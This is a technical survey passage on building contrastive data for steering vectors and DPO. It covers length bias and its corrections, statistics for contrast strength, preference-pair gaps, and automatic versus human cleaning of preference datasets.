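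Overall accuracy on the Qwen test pairs fell from 70.1% to 69.8%, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have kept the biased model. The drop isn't a reason to reject the method, because the longer reply is correct in most of the test pairs, and a model that stops relying on length misses some pairs it used to get right.

### Bias-adjusted DPO

Ferrara and colleagues leave both the labels and the replies as they are and change the DPO loss. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), adds one term:

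$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)] + \theta d\big)\big]$$

For length, $d$ is 1 if the chosen answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the rejected one, −1 if the reverse holds, and 0 otherwise. Training estimates $\theta$, the annotators' bias towards long answers, alongside the model's weights, but the finished model doesn't contain $\theta$.

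The extra term changes each pair's weight in training. At the start of ordinary DPO, every pair has a weight of 0.5. With $\theta = 0.79$, a typical value in the 0.5B runs, the weight is 0.31 if the longer answer won and 0.69 if the shorter one did. If the longer answer wins 73% of the time, the net push towards length is 0.73 × 0.31 − 0.27 × 0.69, or about 0.04, compared with 0.23 in ordinary DPO. The net push would be zero at $\theta = 0.99$.

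On MultiPref, the version with a single $\theta$ for all annotators compares with the older methods as follows:

| Method | Tokens, Qwen 0.5B | Held-out gap | Tokens, Llama 8B | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |

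The held-out gap measures how much better the tuned model predicts people's choices when the two answers differ in length than when they don't. A model with no length preference should have a gap near zero. Token counts alone can't show whether a correction has gone far enough, since nobody knows the right length for these answers.

BA-DPO removes about half of the added length and most of the gap. R-DPO brings answers closer to their original length, but its negative gap means the model is now biased towards shorter ones. Its penalty is fixed per token, and Ferrara and colleagues had already cut it from the published 0.02 to 0.005. At 0.02, the penalty for a 50-token lead is enough to offset the longer answer's entire advantage in the votes, and it overcorrects for any larger lead. Answers fell to 138 tokens at that setting. SamPO lengthened the small model's answers even more than DPO did.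 Equalising the number of terms evidently doesn't help enough when longer answers win more votes.

The small gap for the 0.5B model is less impressive than it looks, because the model had learned little about these people's preferences besides length. In a closely related set of runs, ordinary DPO predicted 64% of choices between answers of different length but only 52% between answers of similar length, where guessing gives 50%. After the correction removed the length preference, it predicted about 52% of both, which is close to guessing. The judge's scores don't settle whether quality suffered, because for the 8B model they followed the length of the answers.

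Suppressing length can also push the model towards another shortcut. When R-DPO's answers collapsed, 70% of them used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. BA-DPO has a similar weakness if the developer specifies only one of two biases. In the signature experiment, the names signalled race as well as gender. Correcting for both removed 89% of the shift in gender, but correcting for gender alone removed only 28%. A developer who corrects for length should therefore also correct for formatting if the annotators favour it.

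The correction also depends on training speed, because the model must not learn the preference before $\theta$ does. In a test with the signatures, the correction removed 93% of the gender bias, but only 72% when the model's learning rate was four times as high.

### Length in data selection

Because DPO's score is a sum, one might expect that dividing it by length would make it a better tool for choosing training pairs. Qi and colleagues select the pairs with the smallest gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies, on the grounds that these are the hardest and teach the most. They picked 10% of Skywork, a dataset of 77,000 pairs, in several ways and trained a reward model on each selection. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was:

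| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smallest gap in total score | 75.9% |
| Smallest gap in score per token | 74.2% |
| Longest pairs | 73.0% |
| Random | 71.9% |
| All the data | 78.1% |

Dividing by length made the selection worse. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that longer replies carry more training signal and that the division favours short pairs, which carry less of it.

The same reasoning could explain why picking the longest pairs beat random choice, since it gives the reward model much more text for the same number of pairs. The margin is only 1.1 points, and it isn't evidence that a bias towards long answers is useful. The rule selects pairs by their length, regardless of which reply is longer, so a pair of two long replies doesn't add to length bias. In Skywork, the chosen replies are shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 2,057 tokens against 2,337.

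### How length enters a steering vector

Averaging activations over a response's tokens keeps longer responses from producing larger totals, but length can still bias a steering vector if activations change as a reply goes on, for instance because openings differ from explanations. Suppose one component grows by 0.1 with each token. Its average is 0.95 over an 18-token flattering reply and 1.45 over a 28-token candid one, so the difference of means contains 0.5 units that have nothing to do with flattery. Using only the last token's activations would double this to 1.0. Averaging over the first 18 tokens of both replies would remove it.

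Cutting replies to equal length doesn't remove differences in how much they explain, and those differences may matter more. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured how steering towards one behaviour changed 66 others, using only vectors that had passed a screening test. The main pattern in the side effects was the shift between elaborate and terse replies mentioned earlier, which accounted for about 64% of the variation. Initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step teaching were at one end, and concise replies were at the other. For instance, steering Gemma 3 4B towards minimal answers lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92 on a four-point scale.

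In text written without steering, the strongest pattern accounted for only 8.6–10.0% of the variation in the same scores, so steering must create most of the pattern found in steered text. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects, so it can't fully explain them. About half of the significant side effects also remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed that pattern. Recomputing the vectors from pairs matched for both length and detail would show how much of the pattern comes from the data, but the study didn't try this.

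In the essay pair, the flattering reply can match the candid one in both detail and length if it also makes two observations and gives two pieces of advice: "I can see which side you are on, and your second paragraph strengthens the first. Keep your opening sentence, then submit the essay just as you wrote it." This reply has 28 words, like the candid one, and is just as misleading about a weak essay as the original praise.

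### When length is the target

The 994 conciseness pairs on *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* are meant to differ in length and style but not in meaning. Some include a neutral version, so a developer can check whether the direction from neutral to concise matches the direction from verbose to neutral.

When verbosity is the trait being steered, the verbose answer should be longer in nearly every pair, and an exception probably means the labels were swapped. Missing content is the confound to look for. If the concise answers drop facts, the vector will partly represent leaving things out, and a model steered towards brevity may omit a warning that the user needs. A reader or an LLM judge can list the claims in the verbose answer and check that each one also appears in the concise answer.

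A developer can also use such a dataset to audit other vectors, by computing a conciseness vector from the same model and layer as the flattery vector and comparing the two. In the earlier example, the flattery vector was (3, 4) and the second coordinate was shortness, so its cosine with a pure conciseness vector would be 0.8. A high cosine is a reason to recheck the flattery pairs, but it doesn't prove that length itself is the problem, because the conciseness pairs also differ in style.

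### When the better answer is rightly longer

Zhao and colleagues concede that human preferences may depend on length. People often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and some users ask for detail. A method that forces the correlation between reward and length to zero would then penalize good answers.

Annotators' votes alone can't show how much of the preference for long answers is justified. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if all annotators share a bias towards long answers, their choices look the same as if length were a real merit. BA-DPO starts from the reference model and stays close to its behaviour, which is a convention and not a finding about quality. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased could establish how much preference for length is right, but they haven't tested this.

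Editing can partly show whether a longer answer needed its extra length. A developer takes a sample of pairs won by the longer answer, has someone trim that answer to the length of the shorter one while keeping every useful point, and asks new raters to compare the two. If the trimmed answer still wins, the extra words weren't needed, and the trimmed version can replace the original in the dataset. If the points don't fit, the length is part of what made the answer better, and the pair should stay as it is.

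## Measuring whether the contrast is strong and consistent

Trimming replies to the same length, removing stock openings and matching the wording make the two sides of a pair more alike, but can also remove some of the target behaviour. For example, if a developer shortens and tones down flattering feedback on an essay to match the candid version, only mild encouragement may be left. After cleaning, the developer therefore needs to check that the two sides still differ enough in the target behaviour, and that they differ in the same way across pairs.

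### Two statistics for steering data

Both statistics use the activations that the developer has already recorded to compute the vector, so they cost almost nothing. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the squared length of the steering vector $v$ with the spread of activations within each side:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma^{+} + \operatorname{Tr}\Sigma^{-}}$$

Here $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma^{+}$ is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the activation over the positive sides, and $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma^{-}$ is the same sum for the negative sides. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's own difference $d_i$, the positive activation minus the negative one:

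$$\bar c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{v\cdot d_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

Suppose activations have two numbers. The first measures flattery, and the second depends on the topic, with 2 for essays and −2 for speeches. Four pairs might look like this:

| Pair | Positive side | Negative side | Difference | Cosine with $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | (1, −2) | (3, 4) | 0.6 |
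| 2 | (4, −2) | (1, 2) | (3, −4) | 0.6 |
| 3 | (6, 2) | (1, 2) | (5, 0) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (6, −2) | (1, −2) | (5, 0) | 1.0 |

The steering vector is (4, 0), with a squared length of 16. The variances are 1 and 4 on the positive side and 0 and 4 on the negative side. They sum to 9, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 16/9, or 1.78. The directional agreement is 0.8. If every positive reply had 3 units less flattery, the vector would shrink to (1, 0), the ratio to 0.11 and the agreement to 0.5. Both statistics are therefore useful for detecting a weak contrast.

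The agreement and the ratio respond differently to the topic. Pairs 1 and 2 each compare an essay with a speech. Swapping their negative sides so that the topics match raises the agreement to 1.0 but doesn't change the vector or the ratio. The ratio counts variation in topic as noise even when matching cancels it. If all four pairs were about essays, the ratio would rise from 1.78 to 16 with the same vector. A developer who aimed only for a high ratio could therefore get one by narrowing the prompts, which makes the dataset worse.

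Small datasets inflate both statistics, because $v$ contains some of the noise of the pairs that produced it. In the earlier example with a target of length 3 and noise of length 20 per pair, averaging 16 pairs leaves noise in the vector with a squared length of 400/16, or 25, compared with 9 for the target. With 16 pairs, even purely random differences would have an agreement of about 1/√16, or 0.25. Comparing each pair with the vector computed from the other pairs removes this bias from the agreement. For the ratio, the developer can swap the sides in a random half of the pairs and recompute it to see how high it still is.

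### How well they predict steering

Bhattarai and Alhanai computed both statistics for six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets: 26 on personality and attitudes, 5 on telling true statements from false ones, and 7 on safety. They computed the vector and the statistics from half of each dataset, and measured steerability, the slope that Tan and colleagues defined, on the other half. They treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation.

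Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which corresponds to about 58% of the variation. Within individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 for the signal-to-noise ratio and from 0.63 to 0.82 for directional agreement. Two other, more elaborate measures of the geometry did worse. When the researchers removed the average differences between datasets, the signal-to-noise ratio still had a correlation of 0.74, although the rank correlation was only 0.56.

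Part of the link between the ratio and steerability may come from how steerability was measured. A longer vector gives a bigger push per unit of the multiplier, and the vector's squared length is also the numerator of the ratio. But length can't explain the whole link, because on the personality datasets, squared length alone had almost no correlation with steerability in the two Llama models (−0.03 and 0.12), while the full ratio had correlations of 0.70 and 0.65.

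To find out why the ratio predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known target direction and many background features. On average, the two sides of the pairs differed only in the strength of the target. Over 6,000 runs with 400 pairs each, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between the learned vector and the true direction. Its correlation with the number of active background features was much weaker (−0.33), and it had none with how much the features overlapped.

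The 0.91 is close to a mathematical necessity. When random noise is all that separates the learned vector from the target, the cosine between them is roughly

$$\cos(v, t) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1}{N\cdot\text{SNR}}}}$$

where $t$ is the target direction and SNR is the ratio without the small-sample inflation. A ratio of 0.01 with 400 pairs gives a cosine of 0.89. The background features had the same distribution on both sides, so the experiment contained no confound and couldn't show how the ratio behaves when there is one.

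Braun had already found the link with directional agreement in a narrower study of Llama 2 7B Chat, which used 36 of the model-written datasets, 250 pairs for each vector and 500 test questions. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering moved the scores the wrong way. The share of such questions ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets and was about a third overall. Shortening a vector can weaken its effect but can't by itself cause these reversals.

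In the most steerable datasets, a single pair's difference was typically about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all differences have similar lengths, the agreement is the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. The individual differences had similar lengths in all the datasets, but in the least steerable ones they pointed in different directions and largely cancelled out.

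A third measure, the discriminability index, looks only at positions along the steering vector:

$$d' = \frac{|m_{+} - m_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(s_{+}^2 + s_{-}^2)}}$$

where $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of those positions on each side. In the four-pair example, the positive sides lie at 4, 4, 6 and 6 and the negative sides all at 1, so $d'$ is 5.7. It falls to 1.4 in the weak version. Topic doesn't affect it there, because topic varies at right angles to the vector. In Braun's data, the index also predicted steering, and the two sides overlapped heavily along the vector in the least steerable datasets.

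Training a classifier to separate the two sides is a poor substitute for this check. When Braun did so, the classifiers completely separated the positive and negative activations, even for the least steerable datasets. But he trained each classifier on 500 positive and 500 negative activations and then plotted the same 1,000 points. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

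A low score can mean that the data are poor or that the model has no single direction for the behaviour. Braun and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because a dataset that steered badly in one of their seven prompt formats tended to steer badly in the others. In the thesis, Braun also concludes that better training data probably can't fix the problem. The experiment doesn't establish this, because all seven formats added instructions, examples or answers to the same questions, so a flaw in the questions would have affected every format. A developer with a low score should therefore try new questions before giving up on the behaviour.

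### How many pairs a vector needs

Directional agreement also gives an estimate of how many pairs are enough. If $c$ is the agreement measured on a large sample, a vector from $N$ pairs will have a cosine of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{1}{N}\left(\dfrac{1}{c^2}-1\right)}}$$

with the vector that unlimited pairs of the same kind would give. Solving for $N$ gives these approximate numbers:

| Directional agreement | Pairs for a cosine of 0.90 | Pairs for a cosine of 0.95 |
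|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13 | 28 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 140 |
| 0.15 | 190 | 400 |
| 0.10 | 420 | 920 |

Braun measured this by drawing random subsets of up to 150 pairs from each dataset, 25 times for each size, and comparing their vectors with the vector from all 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, about what the table gives for an agreement of 0.25. The vectors for more steerable datasets converged with fewer pairs. The comparison slightly overstates the similarity because the 500 pairs include the subset, but that overlap alone would produce a cosine of only 0.45 at 100 pairs.

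Steering performance levels off at a similar point. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B and 70B on model-written questions and found little benefit from using more than 80 to 100 pairs. Vectors made from 160 pairs performed almost identically to vectors made from 800.

Using too few pairs can also damage the model's general ability. At a multiplier of 2, a vector from a single pair cut the 70B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 60%. The loss was 9% with five pairs and 8.4% with 89. Averaging five pairs evidently removed most of the harmful noise, and the remaining loss must have some other cause.

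A steering vector that has stopped changing as pairs are added may still be useless outside the format that produced it. Hao and colleagues also wrote 540 questions like those users might ask, some with two options and some open-ended, and had Llama 3 70B rate the steered answers. Steering made no clear difference to the answers. More pairs in the original format wouldn't have helped, since the vectors had already stopped changing.

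These counts come from multiple-choice data, in which the two sides of a pair differ by one answer. Free-text replies differ in many incidental ways, so their agreement is probably lower and they need more pairs. A developer can measure the agreement on a first batch and look up the number of pairs needed in the table, instead of copying the figure of 100.

### A confound raises the same scores

All of these measures go up when a confound is added to the data. For the earlier (3, 4) example of flattery and shortness, with the same noise in each pair, the statistics with and without the confound are:

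| | Target only | Target and shortness |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the mean difference | 9 | 25 |
| Directional agreement | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Pairs for a cosine of 0.95 with the settled vector | about 410 | about 150 |
| Cosine of the settled vector with the target | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With the confound, the signal-to-noise ratio is 2.8 times as high, the pairs agree more closely, and the vector converges with far fewer pairs, but to the wrong direction. Duplicates have a similar effect, since a hundred copies of one pair would agree perfectly.

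In one of Braun's prompt formats, every positive prompt began with an instruction to show the behaviour and every negative prompt with an instruction to avoid it. When he read the activation before any answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 in most datasets. These data scored far better on this measure than plain questions with answers attached, but they steered no better. The cosine was probably high because the same two instructions appeared in every pair and added the same difference to each. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since all the test questions used the plain format, which may have favoured vectors from that format. It still shows that agreement can rise a great deal without any improvement in steering.

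High scores therefore rule out a weak contrast, but they do not show whether the contrast is the intended one. They are most useful for comparing datasets built in the same way, at the same layer of the same model and with the same number of pairs. No published cut-off applies more widely. A developer can also recompute the scores after repairing a dataset. If matching the lengths within each pair halves the ratio while a judge still finds as much flattery as before, much of the contrast's original strength probably came from length.

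The cosine between each pair's difference and the vector computed from all the other pairs helps to find bad pairs. A pair with a negative cosine may have swapped labels, a refusal on one side, or two replies that hardly differ. It may also be one of the few pairs that counteract a confound, so someone should read such pairs before deleting them.

### How far apart preference pairs should be

In preference tuning, the strength of the contrast is how much better the chosen reply is than the rejected one. Researchers have given answers that seem to conflict about how large this gap should be.

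Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, recommend a wide gap. For each prompt, they sampled 200 replies from the model they planned to train, scored them with a reward model, and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. They then picked the replies with the lowest and highest scores and the five with scores closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. These seven replies make 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets and ran DPO on each with four Llama and Mistral models. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, with a correction for length.

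Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ usually worked best. It gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points more than the conventional pairing of the highest score with the lowest. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$ gave only 34.63%. No pairing made a model worse than it was before DPO.

Xiao and colleagues tracked the training loss of six pairings, and the conventional one had the lowest, so a low loss didn't mean a better model. They suspect overfitting. Another possibility is that the worst of 200 replies is often broken or off-topic, and a model can learn to avoid such text without learning much about quality.

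The rejected reply's exact position in the score distribution may not matter much. For practical use, the team recommends the worst of 5 random replies as the rejected side and the best of all the samples as the chosen side. They call the worst of 5 a good stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but for bell-shaped scores it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. With 400 samples per prompt, the recipe still gave a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring replies.

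The selection rule of Qi and colleagues, which keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap in DPO score, points the other way. They computed the gaps with a Llama 3 model that had already been through DPO, then trained a different model, Tülu 3 8B, on the selected pairs. Its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Dataset | Smallest gaps (10%) | Random 10% | Large margins (SDPO, 10%) | All pairs |
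|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

SDPO, a rival method that selects pairs with large margins and low uncertainty, did no better than random selection on any dataset in this comparison. Selecting pairs with small gaps beat random selection by a consistent but modest 0.9 to 1.3 points.

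The theoretical argument for small gaps is weaker than the empirical results. The argument is that a pair's weight in the DPO gradient shrinks as its gap grows. But that weight depends on the gap measured by the model being trained. This gap starts at zero for every pair, regardless of the gap another model assigns to it.

The selection also sorts pairs by the signed value of the gap, so it starts with pairs that the tuned model ranks in the opposite order from the label. Some of these are hard cases and others are labelling errors. On SHP, a reward model trained on the lowest 5% scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 70.1% for the whole dataset. Mislabelled pairs at the bottom of the ranking would explain the poor result, but so might the smaller amount of data, and the paper reports no result for a random 5%.

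### Learning from weak replies

Geng and colleagues argue that a model can learn more from the difference between paired replies than either reply contains. In one of their experiments, a model trained on pairs with three headings in one reply and two in the other learned to write 81. Their largest test used Tülu 3 8B before preference tuning, when it averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote every chosen reply, and one with 1.5 billion wrote every rejected reply. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 57.5, about the same as the Tülu model. After DPO on these pairs, the Tülu model averaged 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which much larger models wrote replies and GPT-4o ranked them.

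Training a model with DPO on pairs of weak replies can improve it even when training it to imitate the chosen replies makes it worse. In a pilot study on replies from older models, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to copy the chosen replies lowered its score on 8 benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

One experiment tested how large the difference in quality between chosen and rejected replies has to be. It used all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with the larger model's replies always chosen. GPT-4o rated 10,000 replies from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets, which paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- and 14-billion ones, left the model being trained worse than before. In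 both datasets, the rejected replies were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, and both kinds were much better than the trained model's own. Training lowered the probability of both.

Chosen replies from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than Tülu, raised the average by only 2.1 points. Better chosen replies raised it more, but once they were about as good as Tülu's own, further improvements in quality added little.

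A different model wrote each side of these pairs, so the trained model may have partly learned the larger model's style. The two writing models come from the same family, which should limit this effect, and the gains extended to mathematics and knowledge tests that style alone would hardly improve.

### What "gap" means in each study

Much of the disagreement disappears once the three measures are side by side:

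| Study | What the gap measures | How the pairs arise |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Difference in a reward model's scores, in standard deviations for that prompt | Two replies from the model in training |
| Qi and colleagues | Difference in DPO score according to a model already tuned on preferences | Selection from a finished dataset |
| Geng and colleagues | Average difference in GPT-4o's ratings over a whole dataset | One model writes each side |

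A pair can have a wide gap by one measure and none by another. Suppose the candid essay reply is clearly better than the flattering one, but the tuned model has learned to favour praise and gives both the same DPO score. A reward model that scores candour highly would give the two replies very different scores, while Qi and colleagues' method would select the pair because its DPO gap is small. They in effect recommend training on distinctions that existing models still fail to make, which is compatible with wanting the replies to differ clearly in quality. Knowing how often the two kinds of gap diverge requires measuring both on the same pairs.

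The results on quality gaps mostly agree. Training on pairs with a very small gap helps little or does harm, a moderate gap is enough, and widening it further brings no gain. The gaps are measured in units that can't be converted into each other, so 0.55 rating points can't be compared with four standard deviations of reward.

Pan and colleagues' finding that the chosen side matters most is harder to reconcile with the other results. They saw almost no change when they varied the rejected reply, but when Xiao and colleagues kept the chosen reply at $\mu+2\sigma$ and varied only the rejected one, the win rate changed by more than 13 points. Both results could hold if the rejected replies in Pan and colleagues' data were always clearly worse than the chosen ones, but this is a conjecture. Geng and colleagues found that the benefit of better chosen replies soon levelled off, while Xiao and colleagues'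 models mostly kept improving when the chosen reply was the best of a larger number of samples. Different definitions of the gap don't explain this disagreement.

A wide gap in reward also increases the effect of any bias in the reward model. If a bias toward bullet points accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores, independently of everything else, replies four standard deviations apart in reward will differ on average by 1.8 standard deviations in their use of bullet points. The pairs with the strongest contrast are therefore also the most confounded, much as in steering data.

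The goal of all these studies was better answers in general, so their figures don't transfer directly to a single behaviour. For the essay data, the relevant gap is in candour. A developer can have a judge rate both replies for candour alone, drop or rewrite the pairs whose ratings hardly differ, and keep the replies close in everything else. If there are still too many pairs to train on, the developer can reasonably choose those with a small DPO gap, provided someone first reads the pairs with a negative gap to find wrong labels.

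## Automatic filters compared with human validation

A dataset of many thousands of pairs needs automatic filters, and the developer must check whether those filters remove the right pairs. The most direct comparisons of automatic and human cleaning come from preference data. There is much less evidence for steering data, and most of it concerns how well an LLM judge's scores match human scores.

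### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, introduced PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 cleaning methods on four public preference datasets. For each method and dataset, they trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen replies and then ran DPO on the pairs. They scored the trained model's answers with a reward model that was not used for cleaning.

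Two of the methods use GPT-4o to score both replies and flag the pair if the rejected reply scores higher. Four use a committee of six public reward models and flag a pair when either most or all of them score the rejected reply higher. Two more train eight reward models on the dataset itself and flag the pairs with the smallest average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies. The other five use simpler measures, such as the number of topic tags a model assigns to the prompt. Some versions remove the flagged pairs, while others swap the chosen and rejected replies.

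The average rewards for ten of the settings were as follows (only scores in the same column are comparable):

| Cleaning | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
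| Single judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Single judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Keep prompts with most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee voted against gave the highest reward on all four datasets. A single judge was much less reliable. Removing the pairs it flagged was worse than no cleaning on HelpSteer2, and flipping them was worse on every dataset. Across the five methods tested with both removal and flipping, removal did better in 16 of 20 comparisons.

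Removal by majority vote also worked fairly well with other training algorithms and base models. With seven other algorithms, it raised the average reward in 26 of 28 combinations of algorithm and dataset. With four other base models, it did so in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but on HelpSteer2 the reward fell for three of the four models.

Some of these results are hard to explain by data quality. A unanimous vote against a pair is also a majority vote, so the majority filter removes every pair the unanimous filter does, and more. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, the unanimous filter cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while the majority filter raised it to 8.48. The table has no error ranges, and results may vary a good deal between training runs.

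The scoring model may also share the committee's preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, the leaderboard from which the committee came, had the same base model or very similar training data. Six such models may therefore provide far fewer than six independent judgments.

As a second measure, GPT-4o compared 200 answers from each cleaned model with those from the uncleaned one. The majority vote with removal had the highest success rate only on HelpSteer2. Ties count as successes, so a rate slightly above 50% doesn't show an improvement. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the unanimous vote with flipping had a rate of 55.5% even though it halved the reward.

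Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept, to see why removing flagged pairs worked better than flipping their labels. The kept pairs tended to have a clear instruction or a specific question. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The replies to these prompts were usually generic or invented, so flipping the label left a bad pair in the data. Other flagged pairs had correct labels, which flipping made wrong.

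Yeh and Li also read 100 HH-RLHF pairs on which the single judge and the committee disagreed. Usually the two replies were of similar quality, and sometimes both were harmful. They argue that a single judge has to choose one reply and so keeps about half of the harmful pairs, while the committee's mixed votes remove more of them. But if six models vote at random, at least four vote against the label with a probability of 22/64, or 34%, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than a single judge choosing at random. The explanation could still hold if GPT-4o often gives both replies the same score, because a tie keeps the pair.

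Yeh and Li acknowledge that nobody knows the true quality of the labels in the benchmark, so they can't measure recall (the share of bad pairs that a filter catches) or the rate at which a filter flags good pairs. They compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 50 HH-RLHF prompts and report high agreement. But that comparison covered the trained models' answers, so it supports the scoring of the models and not the filters.

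### Human annotators with and without help

Liu and colleagues compared human and automatic cleaning while building a dataset for reward models. They trained a reward model on a small filtered dataset, then added pairs cleaned in different ways and measured the average score on several benchmarks. Cleaning by LLMs alone added 0.1 points, which may be chance. Human cleaning raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting model.

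In a separate test, the same annotators worked with three levels of help:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two replies | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for the pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, LLMs and a strict protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs at each level, so that they couldn't answer from memory. Before annotation, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The choice of pairs could therefore explain the gain of 0.4 points, but not the gain of 3.2.

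People who see only the text may thus add hardly more than an LLM does. The information and tools made the difference. Under the full protocol, annotators had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have an LLM run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. An LLM had also drafted the guideline for each pair. The best human cleaning in this study therefore relied heavily on machine help, and a developer who asks colleagues to skim some pairs shouldn't expect the same benefit.

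Between these extremes, Liu and colleagues used LLM annotators guided by human labels. Each round has four steps:

1. Test the current reward model on pairs that people have verified.
2. For each verified pair, find similar unverified ones. If the model ranked the verified pair wrongly, take the eight most similar. If it was right, take $\lceil 8(1-p)\rceil$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the human label. A model that was 70% confident leads to three new pairs, and one that was 95% confident leads to one.
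3. For each new pair, find similar verified pairs and put them into the annotation prompt as worked examples, with their human labels.
4. Have several LLMs label the new pair several times each, with the two replies in random order, and combine the answers.

The team then retrained the reward model and repeated the procedure, for a total of eight rounds and about a million pairs. In the test of a single round, the human examples added 0.9 points. The text describes this as a gain over plain LLM annotation, but the chart's labels show the change from one setting to the next, so the 0.9 may be a gain on top of human cleaning. Either way, the human labels improved the judgments on pairs that no human had read.

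For the essay data, a developer could carefully label 50 pairs and show the judge the most similar ones alongside each new pair. If the judge tends to mistake polite candour for flattery, a correctly labelled example of polite candour should help more than a longer definition of flattery.

### Removing or flipping a flagged pair

Flipping pairs worsened results in most of the PrefCleanBench comparisons, but it improved them for Liu and colleagues. Their pipeline kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the kept pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. When they added flipped pairs from the 14 million the pipeline had discarded, the average rose to 88.6. Flipping had also helped at every stage in an earlier version of the data.

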